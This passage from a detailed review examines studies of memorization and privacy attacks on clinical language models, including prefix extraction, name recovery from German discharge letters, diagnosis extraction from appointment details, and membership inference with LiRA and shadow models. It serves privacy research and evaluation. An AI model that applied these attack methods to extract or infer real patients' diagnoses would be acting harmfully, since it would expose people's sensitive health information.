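| Locations | 79 | 2% |

The 901 names the model revealed may include names other than patients', because the definition of PHI in this count covered the names of clinicians and hospitals, and the article does not separate patients' names from those of staff. Its one example of a reproduced name is a doctor's, in a line stating who had signed a radiology report. Sign-offs are easy to learn because the same few doctors sign thousands of documents. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model for automated privacy-preserving physician letter* reports that a model trained on 14,479 letters from a radiation oncology department learned the signatures, including the physicians' correct titles. A doctor's name in the output can reveal where a patient received care, but it is much less harmful than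 the patient's own name.

Some of the 3,192 instances may also have been in the prompt. Li and colleagues checked whether each identifier appeared in the patient's record, but they do not describe excluding identifiers already in the prompt. If an attacker types "Patient: Marta Lindqvist" and the model continues with "Ms. Lindqvist reports a cough", the name matches her record but the attacker has learned nothing new. The same can happen with ages, since hospital notes often begin with the patient's age and sex. A model can also guess an age correctly. Li and colleagues report no count for the untuned model, which would have helped to separate copying and guessing from memorization.

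The researchers then read 200 outputs for sensitive content that the tool did not cover. They chose these at random from outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source record, so the results cannot be used to estimate a rate for all 10,000. They found 128 instances, including 30 identifiers that they counted as missed by the tool. Of those 30, 23 were the patient's gender, which is not one of HIPAA's eighteen identifiers and which a model would often guess correctly. The others were five dates or ages and two locations.

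The remaining 98 varied widely in sensitivity. Of these, 32 recorded who had supplied the medical history, as in "The daughter provided medical history." Another 29 were classed as laboratory findings, though the example given is a patient's back pain and spinal stenosis. The rest were 19 histories of substance use, alcohol use or similar problems, nine names or locations of hospitals or physicians, seven medications and two accounts of family trauma. The substance-use histories and the family traumas are the clearest cases of potential harm. Lists of standard identifiers would not cover one of the trauma accounts, in which, with details altered for publication, a patient says that her father has died and she cannot go on.

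### Names in Munich discharge letters

The Yale model learned from whole records, but in many hospital tasks a patient's name appears only in the model's input and never in the answer it learns to write. Szep and colleagues tested whether models memorize such names anyway. They used 26,306 German discharge letters, written between 1996 and 2014, from the orthopedics department of the Technical University of Munich's hospital. The models learned to write each letter's follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. The researchers masked all the identifiers they had found in the plans so that no example would teach a model to write a name.

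The regular attack gave the model the 50 tokens immediately before a name in a training letter and let it write up to 25 more. An enhanced attack added the name's first letter. For a patient named Marta, the regular prompt would end at "Patient:" and the enhanced one at "Patient: M". An output counted as a success if it contained the true name or something at least 90% similar, which allows for abbreviations and misspellings.

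With greedy decoding, the regular attack recovered one name from a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters. The untuned model also produced one. Sampling 32 continuations per prompt yielded 71 correct names from the fine-tuned model and 82 from the untuned one. Szep and colleagues ran the same attacks on 2,553 pathology reports from the hospital. Greedy decoding recovered no names there, and sampling yielded 63 correct names from the fine-tuned model and 72 from the untuned one.

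In the enhanced attack, the model produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 after. Each total contains only 15 different names, so the fine-tuned model produced correct names more often but not a wider range of them. Four more training runs with different random seeds gave between 29 and 36 correct names. All five runs exceeded the untuned model's 25, which is some evidence that fine-tuning caused memorization, though the effect is much smaller than the first run suggests.

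Results for other models are mixed. Each pair of figures gives the totals before and after fine-tuning, using greedy decoding. The last column uses a more lenient scoring method, which the researchers call cross-memorization.

| Model (billions of weights) | Regular attack, correct name | Enhanced attack, correct name | Enhanced attack, any name in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 9,638 → 11,754 |
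| Gemma 3 (1) | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 4,885 → 7,143 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 10,633 → 11,650 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 9,112 → 13,920 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 2,338 → 5,925 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 8,379 → 7,564 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 8,934 → 6,292 |

In the enhanced attack, fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in the four smallest models and lowered it in the three largest. Before fine-tuning, larger models tended to do better. The untuned 12-billion-parameter model got 51 names right without being given even the first letter of the name. It may have guessed common names or copied names already in the 50-token prompt.

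### Why a correct name may be a guess

Cross-memorization counts a generated name as a hit if it occurs anywhere in the dataset. If the next name in a letter is Wagner and the model writes Müller, that counts as long as some letter mentions a Müller. A collection of 26,306 German letters will contain most of the common German surnames, so a model can score well just by writing plausible ones.

The untuned one-billion-weight Llama scored 9,638, which is 82% of the fine-tuned model's 11,754. The difference is within the variation between training runs. Across the five seeds, the fine-tuned model's score ranged from 6,995 to 13,307 and averaged 9,835, only 2% above the untuned score. For this model, the count provides essentially no evidence that fine-tuning caused it to memorize names. The same problem affects the comparison of defenses, for which Szep and colleagues also use the count.

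They found that the fine-tuned model's cross-memorization score in the regular attack rose from 1,604 to 46,186 when the prompt told it that it was performing a data recovery task and should reproduce the original text. They conclude that prompting with a plain prefix gives only a lower bound on memorization. However, the same instruction raised the untuned model's score from 1,940 to 45,637, and each model still produced only two correct names. The simpler explanation is that the instruction makes either model write more names.

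Postal codes are another example of successful guessing. Under the regular attack, the untuned model gave the correct postal code 775 times, using only 19 different codes, while the fine-tuned model did so 30 times. Most of the letters presumably concern people and practices around Munich, and a model that infers the region from the prompt can often guess a code. Across all identifier types, the number of correct identifiers fell from 2,148 before fine-tuning to 1,378 after. An evaluation without the untuned model for comparison would have counted all 1,378 as leaks.

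Szep and colleagues also varied the rank of LoRA, the width of its two thin matrices. Raising it from 8 to 64 gave the one-billion-weight model eight times as many weights to train. With greedy decoding, the enhanced attack recovered 40 names in total at both ranks, but the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. With repeated sampling, it rose from 165 to 199, but the untuned model had already produced 205 different names. More trainable weights may have let the model store a wider range of names, but the evidence is weak.

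The study's finding on repetition also depends on cross-memorization. How often a name occurred in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it (*R*² = 0.237). The researchers take this as a challenge to the view that repetition drives memorization. But their score includes guesses, so it partly measures how common a name is in German. A model may produce "Müller" often regardless of how many times the letters mention it.

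Repeating a name is also different from repeating a passage. Shilov and colleagues found that exact and near-exact copies of whole sequences increase memorization. A surgeon's name might occur in a thousand letters about a thousand patients, but the text before it differs each time, so the repetition does little to link the name to a particular prefix. Names in the letterheads have almost the same surrounding text every time, yet Szep and colleagues report that the model memorized identifiers there only when they raised the learning rate about tenfold. They suggest that context and usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. This is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate these effects.

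The models may have stored names despite the Munich results. Fine-tuning taught the one-billion-parameter model to write the placeholders from the masked plans, which became two and a half times as common in its outputs, so it may have written placeholders in place of some names it had stored. It also gave the true names in training letters a higher probability than the untuned model did. Part of that increase could come from learning how German doctors write letters, and the same measurement on the test letters would have shown how much. An attacker with access to the probabilities could use them to rank a list of candidate names, even if the model never wrote the right one.

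### Who could use a prefix attack

A prefix attack measures how well a model completes a text whose beginning the attacker already has. A high score can reflect memorized patient details, but also standard wording, text copied from the prompt and good guesses. In Ronaghi and colleagues' family-practice model, for example, 36% of the matching tokens were template text. The attack also misses reworded disclosures and content that would emerge only from a different prompt. Its score can therefore overstate or understate the harm to patients.

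The attack suits a hospital testing its own model, because the hospital has the notes. Outsiders usually don't have them, and Ronaghi and colleagues argue that privacy tests should not assume they do. The more of a record an attacker needs to start with, the less the model can add to what the attacker knows. DHInsights' *How to make sure LLMs aren't generating memorized outputs* (2026) likewise reports that, with coded records, an attacker who must first know the dates and values of many laboratory tests has little left to gain.

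A misdirected fax or a photograph of a screen could, however, expose the first page of a record, and the model might generate the next. The Yale results with 200-token prompts, which come closest to this case, suggest that the attacker would obtain a matching passage for perhaps one record in five, though the passage would often contain nothing sensitive. The attacker would also have trouble telling a true continuation from an invented one.

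An attacker might instead hold a complete set of notes with the names removed. Research partners often receive such data, and Szep and colleagues designed their attack with this situation in mind. The partner could prompt the model with the text before each missing name and see what it generates. One correct answer would re-identify a whole letter, so even a low success rate could matter. In Munich, the regular attack's success rate was close to zero, and the untuned models did about as well. A real attacker would do worse, because the prompts would also lack other identifiers.

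Short prompts are the most worrying because an attacker may be able to write one without a leaked note. The first 40 or so tokens of Marta's note contain only her appointment details, which anyone who has seen her appointment reminder and knows her birthday could type in the right order.

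## Extraction by an attacker who knows only facts about the patient

Marta's former partner or a colleague at the bus depot probably doesn't have a page of her record, but may well know her name, her age and how many children she has. An attack that starts from these facts succeeds only if the model connects them to something private. Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) make this point in *KART*, a scheme for describing privacy attacks. An attacker who gets the word "diabetes" out of a model learns only that somebody in the training data is diabetic, unless the model also links the word to a particular name.

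KART describes an attack by what the attacker already knows about the target, what the developer removed from the training text, what other resources the attacker has, and what the attacker wants to find out. Experiments that seem to contradict each other often differ in at least one of these.

### Names and conditions in BERT

Lehman and colleagues filled the gaps that de-identification had left in MIMIC-III with randomly chosen names, then attacked BERT models trained on the notes. Unlike real surnames, which can indicate a patient's ethnic background and so their risk of some diseases, these names are unrelated to the patients' health. If a model links a random name to the right condition, it either learned the link from the notes or got it right by chance.

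They tried several probes, which Nakamura and colleagues classify roughly as follows:

| Known about the patient | Other resources | Wanted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and sex | None | Conditions | Compare how well each condition fits a sentence about the patient |
| Full name and sex | Names, sex and conditions of other patients | Conditions | Train a classifier on known pairs of name and condition |
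| Nothing | Names of other patients | Patients' full names | Train a classifier on known names |
| First name | None | Last name | Have BERT predict the missing name |
| Last name | None | First name | Have BERT predict the missing name |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.61 was far below the 0.93 from ranking conditions by how common they are. This comparison doesn't rule out memorization, because a model could be bad at judging how common conditions are and still rate HIV slightly higher for Marta than for other patients. But a signal that weak would be of little use to an attacker. Lehman and colleagues concluded that simple probes did not meaningfully recover sensitive information, but warned that more sophisticated attacks might.

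Some features of the experiment made successful extraction unlikely. BERT processes at most 512 tokens at a time. If a note gives Marta's name at the top and her HIV status 600 tokens later, the two never appear in the same input, so BERT has no direct way to learn the connection. The probes were also short artificial sentences that barely resembled the notes in which the names had appeared.

Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving*, assumed an attacker with even less information. They had clinical BERT models generate many sentences, sampling each token from the more probable candidates, and searched the results for links between patients and conditions. According to a summary from Stockholm University, the findings strongly suggest that BERT resists this kind of extraction because it generates text so poorly. That would not stop an attacker who scores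 candidate conditions instead of reading generated sentences, and a hospital loses this protection if it switches to a model that writes well.

### Coded records and the perturbation test

Models of coded records are trained without patients' names, so an attacker has to start from demographic details or entries in the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested how much of this information an attacker needs to infer a sensitive diagnosis. They used EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV to predict the next codes in a patient's record. They prompted it with demographics (for this model, only age) or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a record, after removing any code that directly concerned the sensitive condition. They then sampled many continuations and flagged a patient if more than 30% contained a sensitive diagnosis.

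| Prompt | AUROC, infectious disease | AUROC, substance abuse | AUROC, mental health | Flags in all three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 387 |

Age alone never led to a flag. Even with 50 codes, the model found only 11% of the patients with a sensitive mental health diagnosis and 8% of those with substance abuse. The rise in AUROC could come from memorizing patients or from learning medicine without memorizing anyone. A comparison with patients outside the training data would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

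Tonekaboni and colleagues instead used a perturbation test, which changes a personal detail in the prompt and checks whether the model still predicts the sensitive diagnosis. Suppose the model predicts HIV from a prompt that gives Marta's age as 42. If it also predicts HIV at 40, 41, 43 and 44, it is probably relying on a general pattern. If it predicts HIV only at 42, it may have memorized her record. In the two cases the researchers describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction at similar ages. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, as it might in any model that had learned how the condition varies with age.

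To check that the test can detect memorization, the researchers built a toy model that generates strings of digits and programmed it to produce a rare digit, 9, whenever a string began with 0 and 1. Every string generated from that beginning contained a 9, compared with only about 2.5% after any change to the first digit. The test detected the memorization, but the researchers had made it depend on exactly the detail they later changed. A real model might recognize Marta by an unusual sequence of laboratory results, in which case changing her age would leave the prediction intact and the test would miss the memorization. The test could also report memorization where there is none, since the risk of some conditions changes sharply with age.

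They also looked at patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data. Prompting with age and the rare code produced two worrying results, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. But both codes almost name the sensitive condition, so the model could predict it without having memorized a patient. The model flagged nobody among patients over 85, another small and easily identified group.

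In a test similar to Lehman and colleagues' second probe, the researchers trained a classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from EHRMamba2's internal representations of the first codes. The classifier's AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57, but the same model reached 0.72 to 0.75 when given 50 codes and allowed to generate. The classifier probably missed information that the model could use, which is a reason to be careful with failed probes in general, including those on BERT.

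Stibbe and colleagues isolated memorization more cleanly by adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and training a second copy of their small model on the result. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random label. Given the record leading up to the label, the model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.549 for patients it had trained on and 0.500 for others. A version deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test would have revealed strong memorization. The full model had therefore stored something about individual patients, but an attacker who already had the rest of the record could use it to guess the last entry only slightly better than by chance.

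### Six levels of knowledge in family-practice notes

Free-text notes offer an attacker more, because they can contain a patient's name, birth date and appointments alongside the medical history. Ronaghi and colleagues at Stanford and MIT trained Qwen3.5-9B for three epochs on 378,035 such notes from 26,948 patients, with identifiers intact. They then attacked the model using six levels of knowledge, from public facts to a large part of the patient's latest note.

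For each patient, software pulled the relevant facts from the notes and wrote them into a prompt. The model continued the prompt for up to 1,000 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then looked for copied runs of at least 30 tokens and had GPT-5 judge whether the output disclosed the diagnosis.

To separate memorization from general patterns, they compared the matched groups described earlier: for each diagnosis, 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it. They formed the groups by propensity-score matching, which uses age, sex and number of notes to estimate how likely a patient is to belong to one group rather than the other, then pairs patients with similar estimates. They first paired patients who had the diagnosis, one from the training data and one from outside it, and then matched each to a patient without the diagnosis. If the model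 tends to write about abortion whenever the patient is a woman of a certain age, it will do so whether or not it trained on her notes, so subtracting one group's AUROC from the other's removes most of that effect.

These are the AUROCs for patients in the training data:

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Bipolar | PTSD | Anxiety | Depression | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
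| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and chief complaint | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| The above and history of present illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

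With public facts alone, the attack did no better on patients in the training data than on other patients. Adding the name produced an average gap of 0.020 between the two groups, and adding medications produced a gap of 0.024. With appointment details (the patient's name, birth date, latest visit date, doctor and practice), the gap rose to 0.223. It was largest for HIV, at 0.32, and abortion, at 0.29. For patients outside the training data, the same details gave an AUROC of about 0.50 for HIV and 0.62 for abortion.

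The appointment details probably act as a key to the patient's record, but the prompts at this level also differed in form. For the first three levels, the researchers listed the facts and added "patient note:". For the other three, they reproduced the layout of the training notes and let the model continue at the next section. A prompt with Marta's appointment details therefore looks like the top of one of her notes, so the attack is close to a prefix attack with a very short prefix. The researchers did not test the same details in a different layout, so it is unclear how much an attacker who had never seen the template would recover. Another Millbrook patient could learn the layout from a copy of their own note.

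Giving the attacker part of the note did not reveal more diagnoses. One reason may be that the researchers excluded patients whose chief complaint or history mentioned the diagnosis, since the prompt would have revealed it. The remaining patients' diagnoses appeared only in other parts of the latest note or in older notes.

### How much of the copied text concerned the patient

Copying increased even more sharply than disclosure of diagnoses. On average, matching runs made up 4.8% of the generated note when the attacker had only public facts, and 85.6% when the attacker had the appointment details, chief complaint and history. The largest increase again came when the attacker gained the appointment details. At that level, 95.9% of the outputs contained at least one matching run. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, and 28.7% of the continuous copied passages joined text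 from more than one note. So the details of Marta's March appointment could lead the model to reproduce lines from visits years earlier.

The 95.9% figure, unlike the results for diagnoses, has no comparison group, and the model could have learned some of the copied text from anyone's notes. To measure how much, Ronaghi and colleagues compiled a list of 73 section headings and wrote six rules to recognize templated text, such as lines beginning "negative for" and stamps recording when someone last reviewed a section. Under these rules, 36% of the copied tokens were templated. The share was about 87.5% in the review of systems, which contributed more copied text than any other section. Most of what the model copied from the history of present illness and past medical history was specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

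The rules label any text they do not match as potentially revealing. The researchers checked 100 passages of each type by hand and found that all the "templated" labels were correct, but six of the "potentially revealing" labels were wrong. The true share of templated text is therefore probably a little above 36%.

They also searched the whole training collection for each copied passage and found that 45.0% of the passages appeared in the notes of more than one patient. These shared passages can still be harmful. One of the study's examples is a line recording major depressive disorder, in wording that the record software uses for many people. If the model writes that line when prompted with Marta's name and birth date, it has attributed depression to Marta, however many other patients have the same line. Whether a passage is unique helps to show where the model learned it, but the harm depends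 on what the passage says and whether it is true of the person in the prompt.

Templates may also help explain why the attack did so badly on depression and anxiety. A standard psychiatric line in these notes includes "negative for anxiety, crying spells, depression". The outputs mentioned depression more often than any other diagnosis, in 74% of cases on average, and many of those mentions may have been boilerplate. Only about a third of outputs mentioned HIV or abortion, which a doctor has less reason to bring up for a patient without that history.

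### How many patients the model exposed

The AUROCs leave out every output that never mentions the diagnosis. With appointment details, only 76 of the 200 outputs used to test abortion mentioned it clearly enough to count, and only 62 of the 200 for HIV. The study's published rates and group sizes make it possible to work back to approximate counts for all 200 patients:

| Diagnosis | Patients with it | Model correctly says so | Patients without it | Model wrongly says they have it |
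|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 101 | 58 | 99 | 1 |
| HIV | 91 | 31 | 109 | 0 |
| Bipolar disorder | 97 | 34 | 103 | 0 |

The model thus disclosed the diagnosis for more than half of the patients who had had an abortion and about a third of those with HIV. If an output that didn't mention the diagnosis counted as a negative answer, the AUROC would be about 0.78 for abortion and 0.67 for HIV. These are still serious leaks, and they came from a single output per patient. An attacker who took many samples or compared probabilities might expose more people.

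The counts depend on GPT-5's judgments of the outputs. In a random sample of 300 outputs, GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer 85% of the time, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. Fifteen of those 19 relied on symptoms alone, and Ronaghi and colleagues then reviewed every verdict of that type by hand. The other four were among 33 verdicts that cited a named diagnosis or a drug, an error rate of about 12%, and the researchers did not check all verdicts of that type. GPT-5 also identified the patients' true diagnoses from their notes, and these were partly corrected by hand. A "correct" answer therefore matches what the notes appear to record, which a doctor may have recorded wrongly.

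### What a positive answer is worth

When the model wrote that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. This positive predictive value was measured in a test group in which half the patients had had an abortion. The study does not calculate the value for other groups, so the calculation here is an added illustration.

It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which in this case is how many times more often the model makes the statement about patients for whom it is true than about patients for whom it is false. In the test group, 50.5% of patients had had an abortion, so

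$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.505/0.495}\approx 48$$

In the whole training collection, 7.8% of patients had had an abortion, which gives starting odds of about 0.084. If the ratio of 48 holds for the whole collection, the odds after a positive answer are about 4.1 and the predictive value is 4.1/5.1, or 0.80, so one positive answer in five would be false. The predictive value would be lower in an ordinary practice, because every patient in this collection had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, which makes each diagnosis more common than usual. If 2% of an ordinary practice's patients had an abortion in their notes, half the positive answers would be false.

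The ratio is uncertain because it rests on a single wrong answer. The study's 95% confidence interval for the predictive value runs from 0.91 to 1.00. At the lower limit, the predictive value across the training collection would be only 0.46. For HIV, the model made no false statements in about 31 attempts, but the lower limit is still 0.89. Because only 0.99% of the training patients had HIV, about 9% of positive answers would be true at that limit. The test was too small to show whether an attacker could rely on an answer about a rare condition.

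A positive answer could still be more conclusive than this suggests, for two reasons. The patients in the abortion test were matched on sex, and a model would seldom attribute an abortion to a man, so its rate of false answers might be lower among patients in general. Attackers also rarely choose a target at random. A former partner who already suspects that Marta has HIV starts with much higher odds than 1 in 100, and a positive answer could leave them almost certain.

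All these figures assume that the target's notes were in the training data. For patients whose notes were not, the model still writes a fluent and specific note, but its AUROC averaged only about 0.52. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) stress in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that plausibility does not show that an output came from a training record. To verify an output, the attacker has to compare it with known records or find out by other means whether the model was trained on that patient's data.

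They also observe that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way to obtain health information. MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* cites 747 breaches in a 24-month period that each affected more than 500 people in the United States. A criminal who wants records in bulk would do better to steal a database than to query a model. A relative who wants to know one thing about Marta is unlikely to break into a hospital's network, but could easily type her appointment details into a publicly available model.

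### Why the results of 2021 and 2026 differ

Lehman and colleagues recovered almost nothing, while Ronaghi and colleagues recovered passages from most patients' notes. The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Lehman and colleagues, 2021 | Ronaghi and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, which fills in blanks | Qwen3.5-9B, which writes whole notes |
| Size | Roughly 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
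| Longest text processed at once | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens in training |
| Notes | Hospital notes with random names inserted | Family-practice notes with real identifiers |
| Most revealing prompt | The patient's name in an artificial sentence | Appointment details or more, in the layout of a real note |
| Patients | Intensive-care patients, not chosen by diagnosis | Patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses |
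| What counted as success | Ranking a patient's conditions above others | Copying a passage, or attributing a particular diagnosis |

One attack in the newer study resembles the older ones. When the prompt gave only a patient's name and public facts, the average AUROC was 0.57, and being in the training data raised it by only 0.02. The two studies' results therefore do not differ much on roughly comparable attacks. Prompting with a name still extracted little, even though the newer study's model was far larger and could write whole notes.

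This makes the prompt a strong candidate for explaining the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Nobody prompted BERT with a birth date, a visit date and a practice in the layout of a note, and it might have failed even then, because it generates text poorly or because MIMIC-III contained too few names in too few places. By contrast, each real note that followed the template joined the same identifiers to the patient's history, which often repeated text from earlier visits. With 14 notes per patient and three epochs, Marta's name and birth date appeared above her history about 42 times during training. To measure the effect of any one factor, researchers would have to vary it while holding the others fixed, for instance by training BERT and Qwen on the same notes and giving both the same prompts.

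The studies of fine-tuned models at Yale and Munich didn't test this kind of attacker, since their attackers started with text from the record. The tests on coded records didn't either, because those records had no names or birth dates that an attacker could use to target a patient.

Ronaghi and colleagues present their result as evidence that clinically serious leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. They tested one model, one collection of notes and one training method. They selected patients with sensitive diagnoses, so the results do not describe a typical practice's patients. They also trained on notes that included identifiers, which may overstate the risk for developers who remove identifiers first, although the remaining details can still identify a person.

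They attacked the model straight after continued pretraining, without the further training that would turn it into a chat assistant. That training could make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, or more likely to answer a direct question about whether Marta Lindqvist has HIV.

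## Detecting whether a patient's record was in the training data

If Marta's HIV clinic fine-tunes a model using only its own patients' notes, anyone who can show that her notes were in the training data learns that she has HIV, even if the model never outputs anything about her. This kind of attack, called membership inference, can succeed even against models that leak little through extraction.

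The attacker has to start with a candidate record. If that record already mentions HIV, learning that the clinic trained on it adds nothing, so the danger is in records that don't reveal a sensitive condition. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. A blood test may not show that a patient has cancer, but proof that the model was trained on it makes it likely that the patient has or had cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the attack, makes the same point about models built for a particular disease, such as those that choose a drug dose.

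The computer scientist Ben Glocker explains in an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London that membership in a broader dataset reveals less. Proof that someone's notes are in MIMIC-III would show that the person was in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, but not why. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that detecting membership need not be a privacy risk, especially if the developer de-identified the data. They see a significant risk if the information that reveals membership also singles out one person, such as a diagnosis nobody else in the data has.

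### From a loss threshold to shadow models

A model usually predicts a text better after training on it. The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on a candidate record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. Early attacks applied one threshold to every record, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). This ignores how hard each record is to predict. A note that combines unusual facts could have a high loss even after training, while a note made of standard phrases has a low loss in any clinical model.

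A reference model helps to correct for this. The attacker takes a similar model that did not train on the record *x* and calculates

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

from the probabilities that the two models give to the record. Divided by the number of tokens, this is the reference model's loss minus the target model's loss, and a large value suggests membership. But a single reference model gives no indication of how much the loss varies by chance from one trained model to another.

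LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, estimates that variation. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, with the candidate record in the training data of some and not of others. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to the scores of each group and compares how well the two distributions explain the target model's score *s*. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes the result as a log-likelihood ratio, which in full is

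$$\Lambda(x)=\ln\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from shadow models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). The losses in this example are invented:

| | Marta's note | A routine note |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data? | Yes | No |
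| Target model's loss | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Verdict with a loss threshold of 0.80 | Not a member (wrong) | Member (wrong) |
| Reference model's loss | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| Reference loss minus target loss | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Mean loss of shadow models trained with the note | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Mean loss of shadow models trained without it | 1.60 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 403 | 1.06 |

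For Marta's note, the target model's loss is half a standard deviation from the "in" mean and 3.5 standard deviations from the "out" mean. So Λ is (3.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 6, and the likelihood ratio is e⁶, or about 403. An attacker who initially estimated a 1% chance that the note was in the training data would raise that estimate to about 80%. For the routine note, the estimate would stay at about 1%.

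Training the shadow models takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes a version that takes less. It uses only models trained without the record and calculates how rarely such a model would fit the record as well as the model under attack does. For Marta's note, about one in 4,300 would. The attacker can reuse these models to test any other record that was not in their training data.

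### Tests on clinical BERT and GPT-2

In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tested whether attacks could identify the texts used to train clinical language models. They knew of no earlier tests of this kind. They trained BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and the generative model GPT-2 on hospital notes for four epochs. They measured leakage as the percentage of training texts that an attack flagged as training data minus the percentage of other texts it flagged. For example, leakage would be 7% if the attack flagged 54% of the training texts and 47% of the others.

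One query-only attacker flagged a text as training data if its loss was below the average training loss. Against BERT trained on notes from the US Veterans Health Administration, the leakage was 1.27% after one epoch and 2.03% after four. Averaging the loss over each patient's texts raised the leakage after four epochs to 2.91%.

An attacker with full access to the model did better. The most effective attack used the model's gradients, which show how training on a text would change each weight, and reached 7% against GPT-2 trained on MIMIC-III. However, the researchers fitted this attack using a fifth of the training and test data, labeled by membership. Outsiders usually lack such labels, although a hospital auditing its own model has them.

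Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, suspected that weak attacks had produced these low figures, which made clinical BERT look fairly safe. They attacked the BERT models from Lehman and colleagues' study, using a BERT model trained on medical research texts as the reference. Since BERT does not directly give the probability of a whole text, they repeatedly hid 15% of the tokens and measured how well each model predicted them. The table gives AUROCs for snippets of 20 to 60 tokens and for all of a patient's notes together, with two sources of non-members.

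| Source of non-members | Snippet, loss only | Snippet, with reference | Patient, loss only | Patient, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III notes left out of training | 0.662 | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| i2b2, another collection of medical notes | 0.812 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the MIMIC-III non-members, the loss attack found 15.6% of the member snippets and the reference attack found 79.2%. So models from which Lehman and colleagues extracted almost nothing can still reveal whose notes they trained on. An attacker needs only a measurable shift in probability to detect membership, but can extract Marta's diagnosis only if the model links her to it more strongly than to other diagnoses.

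### Why many attacks on large models score near chance

In newer tests on large models, attacks have often performed weakly. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, which answers questions about patient records from MIMIC-IV. They used 10,000 question-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data. The loss attack had an AUROC of 0.54 and found 1.46% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Attacks based on the least probable tokens had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.55.

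The loss attack did just as well on paraphrases of the questions and answers. This could mean that Llemr memorized facts rather than wording, or that the training questions were already slightly easier. Nemecek and colleagues did not use reference or shadow models, which would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well Llemr would withstand a stronger attack.

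In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger attacks work on language models at scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text and attacked them with LiRA. After one epoch on an amount of data matched to the model's size, the highest AUROC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. Weak attacks therefore only partly explain why membership is hard to detect. Even a strong attack may have little to detect when a model sees each text once among millions of others.

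The attack works better when the model trains on the same records repeatedly. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, which raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

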